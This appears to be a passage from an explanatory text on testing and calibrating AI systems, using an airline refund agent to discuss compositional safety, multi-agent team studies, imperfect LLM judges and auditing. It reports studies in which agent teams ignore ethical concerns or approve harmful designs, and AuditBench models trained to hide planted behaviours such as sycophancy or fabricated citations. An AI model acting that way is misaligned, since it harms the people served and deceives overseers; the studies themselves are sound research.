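Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that the agent gets 99.9% of steps right in easy cases and 90.9% in hard ones, which still averages 99%. It now completes about 86% of all runs without an error, far more than 60.5%, but fewer than one in a hundred of the hard cases. If the hard cases are passengers with connecting flights on two airlines, almost none of them gets a correct answer, and a tester who sees only the overall figures of 99% and 86% can't tell.

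Clustered errors therefore help a chain, where every step must succeed, but harm a set of checks where only one must succeed, because a common cause can defeat all the checks at once. Clustering also reduces how much a tester learns from each step. A hundred runs of 50 steps contain 5,000 steps, but if errors cluster by run, these may provide little more information than a hundred independent observations. A tester who treats them as 5,000 independent observations will be too confident in the result, even if the estimated error rate is right.

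### Two safe sets that are unsafe together

Even parts that never make a mistake can be dangerous in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a very small example.

Spera describes a system by its *capabilities*, the things it can do, and by rules that state which capabilities together make another one available. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything added by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

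The example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. Its only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f available.

- Starting from {u₁}, the rule does not apply, so the closure is {u₁}, which is safe.
- Starting from {u₂}, the closure is {u₂}, which is also safe.
- Starting from {u₁, u₂}, the rule applies and the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

At the airline, u₁ might be the ability to read passengers' card details, and u₂ the ability to send messages to any address. A customer service agent with only u₁ cannot send the details to outsiders, and a marketing agent with only u₂ does not have the details. If the airline lets the two agents share notes, the marketing agent can receive card details and send them outside the company.

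Two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together only because the rule requires one capability "and" another. If a single capability were always enough to unlock the next, anything reachable from the two sets together would already be reachable from one of them.

The example refutes the general principle that safe parts make a safe whole, but it does not show that any particular pair of agents is dangerous, or how often dangerous pairs occur. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs with several tools contained joint dependencies of this kind. Most of these could be harmless, as in Spera's travel example, where an agent needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. Engineers can still check a combination if they know all the rules, because a computer can then work out the closure of the joint set quickly, but in practice they rarely know them all.

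Spera works for Minerva CQ, a Californian company, and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods for verifying safety, which gives Spera a commercial reason to argue that checking components is inadequate. Readers don't have to trust Spera about the counterexample, because they can verify it in a minute. Other parts of the paper deserve more caution. One theorem implies that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the counterexample, u₂ adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that already contains u₁, so the theorem is wrong as stated.

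The underlying idea is also old, as Spera acknowledges. For decades, security researchers have studied how attackers combine permissions that are harmless on their own. Companies apply the same idea when they bar the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it.

### Contracts between the parts

Computer scientists have had a reply to this problem since the 1980s. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, an engineer does not try to show that a part is safe without qualification. The engineer states what the part needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return, and then checks that every assumption is covered by another part's promise or by a stated condition on the outside world. For the airline's refunds, the contracts might look like this:

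| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Every page in the library carries the dates on which it applied. | It returns only pages in force on the date of booking. |
| Model | The page is in force on the date of booking. | Its payment instruction follows the page and carries a unique code. |
| Payment tool | Every instruction carries a unique code. | It carries out each instruction exactly once. |

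The guarantee in each row supplies the assumption in the next. So if the clerk who maintains the library dates every page correctly, passengers receive what the rule in force allows, and receive it only once. Comparing guarantees with assumptions would have exposed the original fault before anyone ran the system, because the search tool guaranteed only the best-matching page.

The method requires someone to write down every assumption that matters, including those that seem too obvious to mention. It also requires the guarantees to hold whenever the assumptions do. A programmer may be able to prove this for the payment tool, but nobody can prove it for a model that reads ordinary language.

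Engineers can weaken each guarantee to a failure rate. If the search tool fails to meet its guarantee in 2% of cases, the model in 1% and the payment tool in 0.1%, then at most 3.1% of refunds can go wrong because of these parts, even if the failures aren't independent. The rates must hold for the cases the system meets in use, so the argument still depends on a form of premise 2. For long chains the bound is also weak, since 50 steps that each fail 1% of the time could spoil up to half of all runs.

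Circular guarantees are another problem. Suppose the model's guarantee holds only if the checker catches its errors, and the checker's guarantee holds only if the model has read the page correctly. Both can then fail together without either violating its contract. The usual remedy is to order the guarantees in time, so that each part must meet its guarantee at every step as long as the other has met its own through the previous step.

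Contracts on the form of messages are easier to enforce than contracts on their meaning. For example, a program can guarantee that the amount is a number below the ticket price, but not that it is the right number. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proposes a formal language for connecting agents that keeps their interfaces compatible by construction. Banu adds that how well the connected agents behave must still be tested by experiment, and reports mostly harmless combinations and one harmful one.

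Spera doubts that contracts resolve the counterexample, because neither part in it breaks a guarantee, and because contract methods check a fixed assembly against a property chosen beforehand. The first objection is weak, because the airline could write into the customer service agent's contract that its output must never reach an agent that can send messages outside the company. Connecting the marketing agent would then violate the contract. The objection about fixed assemblies is more serious, because if agents can load new tools or call new agents during a run, a person or program has to repeat the comparison each time.

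### Teams of agents that each behave well alone

Several groups have tested whether these difficulties matter in practice by comparing one agent with a team of agents built on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical behaviour. In ten of them, an imaginary consultancy writes a proposal for a client, and the scenarios are based on real cases in which American regulators punished companies. One client is a regional bank that wants higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team builds a news recommender or a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

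With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A model graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents more often refused the job outright, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their gap was smaller than the grading model's, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the model's grades suggest.

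The transcripts suggest that this happens because the manager of a team divides the work. A single agent sees the whole problem, but a team member asked only for financial projections produces only those. Some agents did raise ethical concerns by email, but others ignored them and later left them off their messages. In one run of the recommender task, an agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method and then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Premise 2 fails here because the agents were working on a different task from the one a single-agent test would have given them, not because they had become worse at ethics.

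The size of the gap varies by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the drop in ethics score from working in a team, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the recommender task. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly none with two OpenAI models. One of these scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. Across 90 randomly chosen consultancies, how the agents were organised made little difference, so the strong effect of speaking order in the credit experiment does not carry over to every kind of team.

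Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the two software tasks to find the cause and a remedy. Their basic team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight pieces, and the coders could not message each other. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to write a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach the detection target would already cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and the study used a single agent's choice as the standard.

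They ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. The table gives the difference between the team's safety score and the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for the recommender it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points | between −12 and −17 |
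| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. No one could have predicted either gap from a test of the model alone, and a team test on the recommender would have been badly misleading about the sepsis program.

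Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to *diffusion of responsibility*, the psychological term for people's tendency to act less when others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data. When they noticed that it missed sick patients, they more often left the problem to someone else or explained it away. In a statistical model of the sepsis runs, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original difference.

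That percentage needs some caution because the behaviours were observed, not assigned by the experimenters. The model that labelled them also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. In the recommender task, the same explanation worked consistently only for Opus 4.7.

The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team and observed the effect. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with this remedy did about as well as a single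 agent that had been told to take responsibility for safety. On the recommender task, they came within a few points of the single agent, except for Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. All five models were Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with others.

The airline has a similar gap: none of its five parts has the job of asking if the passenger got the right amount.

### Separate agents for separate people

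The agents in these teams shared a goal. In practice, agents often act for different people and interact only because they need the same budget, calendar or booking. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied 77 such scenarios in four settings, with up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent.

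In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. The teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

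In another setting, groups of people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working text before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of them. The sender had sent the message and the recipient could read messages, so tests of the individual agents would have found nothing wrong.

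Paliskara and colleagues then changed the ordering software so that no agent could place an order while it had unread messages. This rule is a contract between parts, enforced by a program. When the researchers repeated runs that had previously failed, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them with the change and 46% without it. Allowing only one lead agent to place the order barely helped, because the lead could still order too early.

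Letting agents message each other did not always help. In a clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams met the goal in 70% of cases when they could message each other and in 81% when they could not. The teams without messaging still shared a calendar and patient notes, which apparently helped them more than messaging would have.

An even simpler experiment shows why testing agents one at a time can miss a fault. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two servers. By the last round of one version, nine jobs remained. Server A could complete at most six of them and server B at most two, so seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight. All the agents were correctly told that A had recovered from a failure. In each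 of 24 groups that ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and had also been told that such a recovery would last, all nine agents chose A and completed six jobs.

Each agent acted on good evidence. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have done better at B, where its job was certain to finish, than at A, where its chance of finishing was six in nine. But nine copies of a model given the same input tend to make the same decision.

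In another test with two other models, the experimenters gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When every agent in a group had a different number, the group completed more jobs than when all had the same one, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed. For example, two agents might choose between two servers that can each do one job, with each agent picking either server half the time. If they always choose the same server as each other, they complete one job, and if they always choose different servers, they complete two. A tester who examined either agent alone would record 50% in both situations and couldn't tell from that figure how many jobs the pair would complete.

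### When teams do better

Teams are popular because they often work. In Shen and colleagues' study, teams scored much higher than single agents on the business goals. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their own teams also improved greatly with better instructions. In the clinic, rules such as finishing the booking before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Only the teams received the new rules, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it does show that the weakness was not inherent in having many agents.

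Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table compares the average success of the worst and best kinds of team with that of a single agent.

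| Tasks | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams performed about the same as single agents (−0.3%). The effect depended on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, separate agents can study regulation, company filings and the effects on operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe that was instantly available and another to check an inventory that every agent could see, and it used much of its budget on messages. Teams also tended to help little where a single agent already succeeded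 more than about 45% of the time. The models date from 2025, and a team with a larger budget than a single agent might do better than these figures suggest.

The paper also reports that teams whose agents work separately and simply pool their answers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. In the paper's current version, these figures are *trace-level* estimates, based on the text that agents produce, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They do not mean that teams fail 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a single agent. The *task-level* measure, which divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, is between about 1.1 and 1.3.

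Trace-level amplification cannot mean the same thing as an increase in task failures. Single agents failed in 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often. The separately working teams failed in 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

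Kim and colleagues also tried to predict results from measurable features of the model, the task and the team. Their formula correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. Engineers can thus sometimes tell from the parts and the plan which design to try first, but not yet how well it will work.

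### Recovering part of the argument

Tests of the parts can support some conclusions about the whole if testers measure the effect of combining the parts instead of assuming it. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers use tests of the parts to predict how the assembled system will perform, then run the system and compare its actual performance with the prediction. The difference is the effect of combining the parts. Testers can repeat the comparison with the same agents connected in other ways, and they can introduce known errors into the messages between agents to see how far each error spreads.

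To tell whether a change has improved the system, testers need to know how much its results vary from run to run when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues cite a review which found that seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation. An airline that compared 20 runs of an old arrangement of agents with 20 runs of a new one could easily mistake chance variation for improvement.

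They also recommend reassessing the whole system whenever its membership or structure changes, and quote a warning from earlier work that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The recommendation applies even when a change looks like an improvement. If the airline replaces its model with a newer one that scores better on all 500 refund cases, it cannot tell from the experiments with Claude teams whether the refund system will get better or worse.

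## Calibration: checking the tests and the system's own confidence

The score on those 500 refund cases also depends on who or what marks the answers. If a model marks them and gives higher marks for confident wording, the newer model could score higher without making better decisions. Testers therefore have to *calibrate the test*, which means running it on cases whose true answers they already know, to learn how often it errs and in which direction.

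Calibration can also refer to a system's own confidence. A system has *calibrated confidence* if the probabilities it outputs match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the refund decisions it rates as 80% certain are correct. An airline can have one kind of calibration without the other. For example, its checker might catch every wrong refund while the model assigns 99% confidence to all its decisions.

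### Hubble's mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and discovered within two months that it could not focus properly. Its 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat towards the edge, an error ten times the tolerance. Yet the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had measured the mirror and found it better than the contract required. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the error to the measuring device.

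Opticians shape such a mirror by polishing it, measuring the light it reflects, and polishing again wherever the shape is still wrong. Perkin-Elmer checked the shape with a *reflective null corrector*, an optical template made of two small mirrors and a lens. To position the lens, a technician reflected a beam of light off the end of a metal rod. A cap with a small hole covered the end, and some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away beside the hole. The light probably bounced off this bare patch instead of the rod, which put the lens 1.3 millimetres out of place. The adjusting screws could not move the lens that far, so the staff added spacers. The opticians then polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape.

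An instrument is *precise* if it gives nearly the same reading every time, and *accurate* if the reading is right. Measuring the mirror again with the same device could only confirm that the device was precise.

Two other instruments did show the error. One imitated a perfect mirror, so it should have produced a pattern of straight lines under the template device, but the lines were distorted. The other, a null corrector made only of lenses, showed the fault when the staff used it to measure the finished mirror's curvature. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed both results on the instruments, which they considered less precise than the main device. NASA's investigators later found that the imitation mirror was accurate to 0.14 wavelengths of the test light and the lens-only corrector to 0.02. The mirror's error was about 0.4 wavelengths, so both instruments were accurate enough to reveal it.

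Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the main device "certified" and the others "uncertified", but they never defined the terms, and the investigators found no record of a certification. The company had also used one device both to shape the mirror and to approve it, so a single misplaced lens gave the mirror the wrong shape and hid the error. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings similarly helped both to shape and to approve the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

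Suppose the airline's automatic checker passes 97% of 50,000 refunds, while a clerk who reads 100 of them finds ten wrong. The checker's larger sample makes its figure more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. To find out which is wrong, the airline has to test both on refunds with known answers.

### LIGO's planted signal

LIGO is an American observatory that searches for gravitational waves, the minute distortions of space that spread out when, for example, two black holes merge. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly, so the analysts had no real example on which to test their methods. They agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data and seal the details in an envelope. The analysts knew only that the data might contain no fake signals, one or several.

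According to LIGO's account, a strong fake signal appeared on September 16, 2010. The scientists on duty treated it as real and alerted partner telescopes, and hundreds of people spent months looking for a mundane explanation. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened the envelope on March 14, 2011, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video.

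The exercise measured whether the search could recognise a signal. The analysts also had to know how often noise alone would look like one. To estimate this, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, shifted one detector's data in time against the other's. A real wave reaches both detectors almost at once, so any match that appears after a shift of five seconds or more must be a coincidence. They tried every multiple of five seconds on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of coincidences. They concluded that noise would produce a candidate this strong about once in 7,000 years.

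Secrecy made this a test of people as well as software. According to slides from LIGO (2017), analysts had reason to suspect a fake even if they hoped for a Nobel Prize, and reason to fear missing a real discovery even if they suspected a fake. The airline could test its human reviewer similarly by mixing wrong refunds into the daily summaries and having the payment tool block any that the reviewer approved. Unlike an announced trial, this would show how carefully the reviewer normally reads.

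According to the envelope, the analysts' colleagues had meant to plant a black hole and a neutron star in one part of the sky, but the analysts had identified two merging black holes in another. The analysts had read the data correctly; the software that planted the signal was out of date and had two bugs, one of which reversed a sign for one detector. The "known" answer in a calibration case can therefore be wrong too, so a disagreement is a reason to check both the analysis and the answer.

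An earlier exercise had exposed a weakness in the search. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence*, report that one planted signal fell in a period when earthquakes near Sumatra shook the Louisiana detector. A filter for bad data had removed that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. It stood out in a second list that included such periods, but the analysts learned its details before they examined that list. A test of the detection software on clean data would not have revealed the filter's effect.

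### Correcting the score of an imperfect judge

One or two planted signals can reveal a weakness but are too few to measure an error rate. Testers who use a language model as a judge need to know its *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it fails. They estimate both by having a person mark a few hundred answers and comparing the judge's verdicts with the person's.

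The judge passes an answer either because the answer is correct and the judge recognises it, or because the answer is wrong and the judge is fooled. In the long run, therefore:

raw pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

raw pass rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

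true rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 40% of an agent's answers. The true rate is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. Counting 1,000 answers leads to the same result:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 | 17 | 167 |
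| Wrong answers | 250 | 583 | 833 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Most of the answers that the judge passed are wrong. The judge is much less misleading about a good agent. If 75% of the answers are correct, its two kinds of error cancel out and the raw rate is also 75%. Above that point, the raw rate is lower than the true rate. The raw rate also understates differences in performance, rising by only six points for every ten-point rise in the true rate.

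Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. If the testers in the example estimated the judge's two rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 29%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 100 wrong answers, so running the agent on another 10,000 cases would hardly narrow the interval. The testers would do better to find more wrong answers for the judge to mark.

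They might do better still without the judge. If the person who marked those 200 answers had instead marked 200 of the agent's answers chosen at random, the interval would be about 12% to 22%. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before a corrected judge can give a better estimate than the same amount of human marking, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, none of the seven judges they examined was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

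### Rare failures among false alarms

Testers of a system that usually works want to find its few failures. Suppose one in 1,000 of the airline's payments is wrong, and a judge flags 90% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 payments, it flags nine of the ten wrong ones and about 100 of the 9,990 correct ones, so only about 8% of the payments it flags are wrong.

Even if no payment had been wrong, the judge would have flagged about 100. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about ten in either direction, so the testers cannot tell from the 109 flags whether there were any real failures. The correction formula shows the same thing. However good the system is, the share of flagged payments does not fall below the judge's false alarm rate (1 minus its specificity) in the long run, and testers cannot detect failures much rarer than this from that share.

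A bigger test would help only if the testers knew the judge's false-alarm rate almost exactly. Trying the judge on 1,000 correct payments would give them that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, a margin six times the failure rate they want to measure. To narrow the margin to 0.05 points, they would need a clerk to verify about 150,000 correct payments.

It takes less work to have a person read only the 109 flagged payments and pick out the nine wrong ones, about 1% of the work of reading all 10,000. This gives the airline nine errors to fix and a minimum for the failure rate. The tenth error remains among the 9,891 payments that nobody has read. To learn how many failures the judge misses, the airline would again have to plant some.

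### One calibration for two models

Marking answers by hand is expensive, so testers would like to calibrate a judge once and use the result for every model they compare. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge marks correct and wrong answers from a new model as reliably as it marked each kind in calibration. The correction then remains valid even if the new model gives more correct answers, because sensitivity depends only on how the judge marks correct answers and specificity only on how it marks wrong ones. Several other methods lack this advantage because they assume that the share of correct answers is the same in calibration and in use.

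But a new model may also make a different kind of mistake. Suppose the airline's old and new agents both decide 80% of refunds correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for the old agent but only 0.5 for the new one, whose explanations for wrong decisions are more persuasive. The judge passes 78% of the old agent's decisions and 82% of the new one's. If the airline corrects both figures with the old agent's calibration, it gets 80% and 87%. The correction increases the false improvement from four points to almost seven.

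*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error of this kind with real models. Fiedler, who works for the job-search company Indeed, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows what testers would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge.

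| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with a calibration for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human marks for each model, adjusted with the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model first, and its interval was far from the true value. This judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any error when J is small. The last method in the table starts from a person's marks on a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust them. It ranked the right model first, but it overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

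Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before trusting a comparison. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points. A good result on this check therefore does not make a shared calibration safe. If the result is bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing whichever method gives the preferred answer.

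### Planted behaviours in language models

The tests described so far check individual answers. An *audit* is harder because the auditor must find an unwanted tendency in a model without being told what to look for. To calibrate audits, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. Many of the models then disclosed their behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers also trained them, in two ways, not to disclose it.

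An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used an auxiliary model to write the beginnings of many different texts, had the model under investigation continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent all the results.

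When the agent had to write the beginnings itself, the same technique worked no better than chat, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it. Other tools produced useful evidence in separate trials but did not help the agent find more behaviours. One tool supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. With these summaries, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It had pursued Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. For another model, the summaries plainly described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

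Like any component, a tool that works well alone may add little to an investigation. The score of 58% also measures only sensitivity, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses. It does not show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which a company using the audit also needs to know. Such false reports can happen. One tool, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

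### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Calibrating a test on planted faults is useful only if the test would perform similarly on natural ones. In AuditBench, the result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that had developed its tools on the easiest group would have been far too optimistic about how well they would work on the hardest.

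Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. They created each behaviour through short, narrow training, which tends to leave a recognisable trace inside the model, whereas a tendency that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But the planted behaviours could also be harder to find, because the researchers trained their models to conceal them. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to conceal its sycophancy, and users noticed it within days. Probably some natural faults are easier to detect than planted ones and others are harder.

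LIGO's analysts could plant realistic test signals because Einstein's theory of gravity predicts in detail the signal from two merging black holes. The first real signal, which arrived in September 2015, did come from such a merger. No theory predicts what a language model's hidden faults will look like, so the best substitute may be to replay faults that have already occurred. The airline could put its expired 48-hour page back into a copy of the policy library and check whether its current tests detect it. This would cover only the kinds of fault that someone has already discovered.

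### When a system states its own confidence

Tests find some faults before release, but in daily use the airline still has to decide which refunds to pay automatically and which to send to the reviewer. It could base that decision on the model's stated confidence, if that figure reliably reflects how often the model is right.

Suppose the model states a confidence with each of 1,000 decisions, and a clerk later checks them all.

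| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points. The model is slightly underconfident at 60% and overconfident above that. The airline could correct this by reading "95%" as 85% and adjusting the other two figures in the same way. A developer can use the same method to check forecasts about a system's behaviour after release.

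A low calibration error does not make the confidence useful. The model was right in 76.5% of all decisions, so if it had stated 76.5% every time, its error would have been zero, but the airline could not have used the confidence to choose which refunds to review. Averages can also hide opposite errors. Of the 500 decisions at 95%, 400 might be for simple tickets, with 380 correct, and 100 for tickets with connecting flights, with 45 correct. The corrected figure of 85% would then be too low for simple tickets, where the true rate is 95%, and nearly twice the true rate of 45% for connecting flights.

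Language models have often been badly overconfident on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level questions, has models state their confidence in each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered fewer than 4% correctly. Its calibration error, a measure closely related to the gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 90 points, so it was usually almost certain of a wrong answer. The questions were selected because leading models of the time got them wrong, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions. Newer models answer far more of them correctly.

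The tests may be part of the cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give no points for wrong answers or for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The expected score for answering with confidence c is then c − 3(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 75%.

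Testers can be overconfident too. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should capture the true value in 95% of its uses, and a simulation can check this because the programmer sets the true value. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At most of these levels, the usual interval around a judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while their corrected interval contained it in about 95% of runs. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected interval contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. These results assume that the judge behaves the same way in calibration and in use. In Fiedler's simulations, the more differently the judge treated two models, the less reliable their shared correction became, until its interval contained the true value less often than one based on the raw scores.

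### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of answers instead of one answer with a probability attached. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability the user chooses, even if the model's stated probabilities are wrong.

For the airline, the possible answers are a refund, a travel credit and nothing. To build sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, the airline proceeds as follows:

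1. It takes 99 past cases in which a clerk has established the right answer.
2. For each case, it calculates how strange the right answer looked to the model, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
4. For a new case, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

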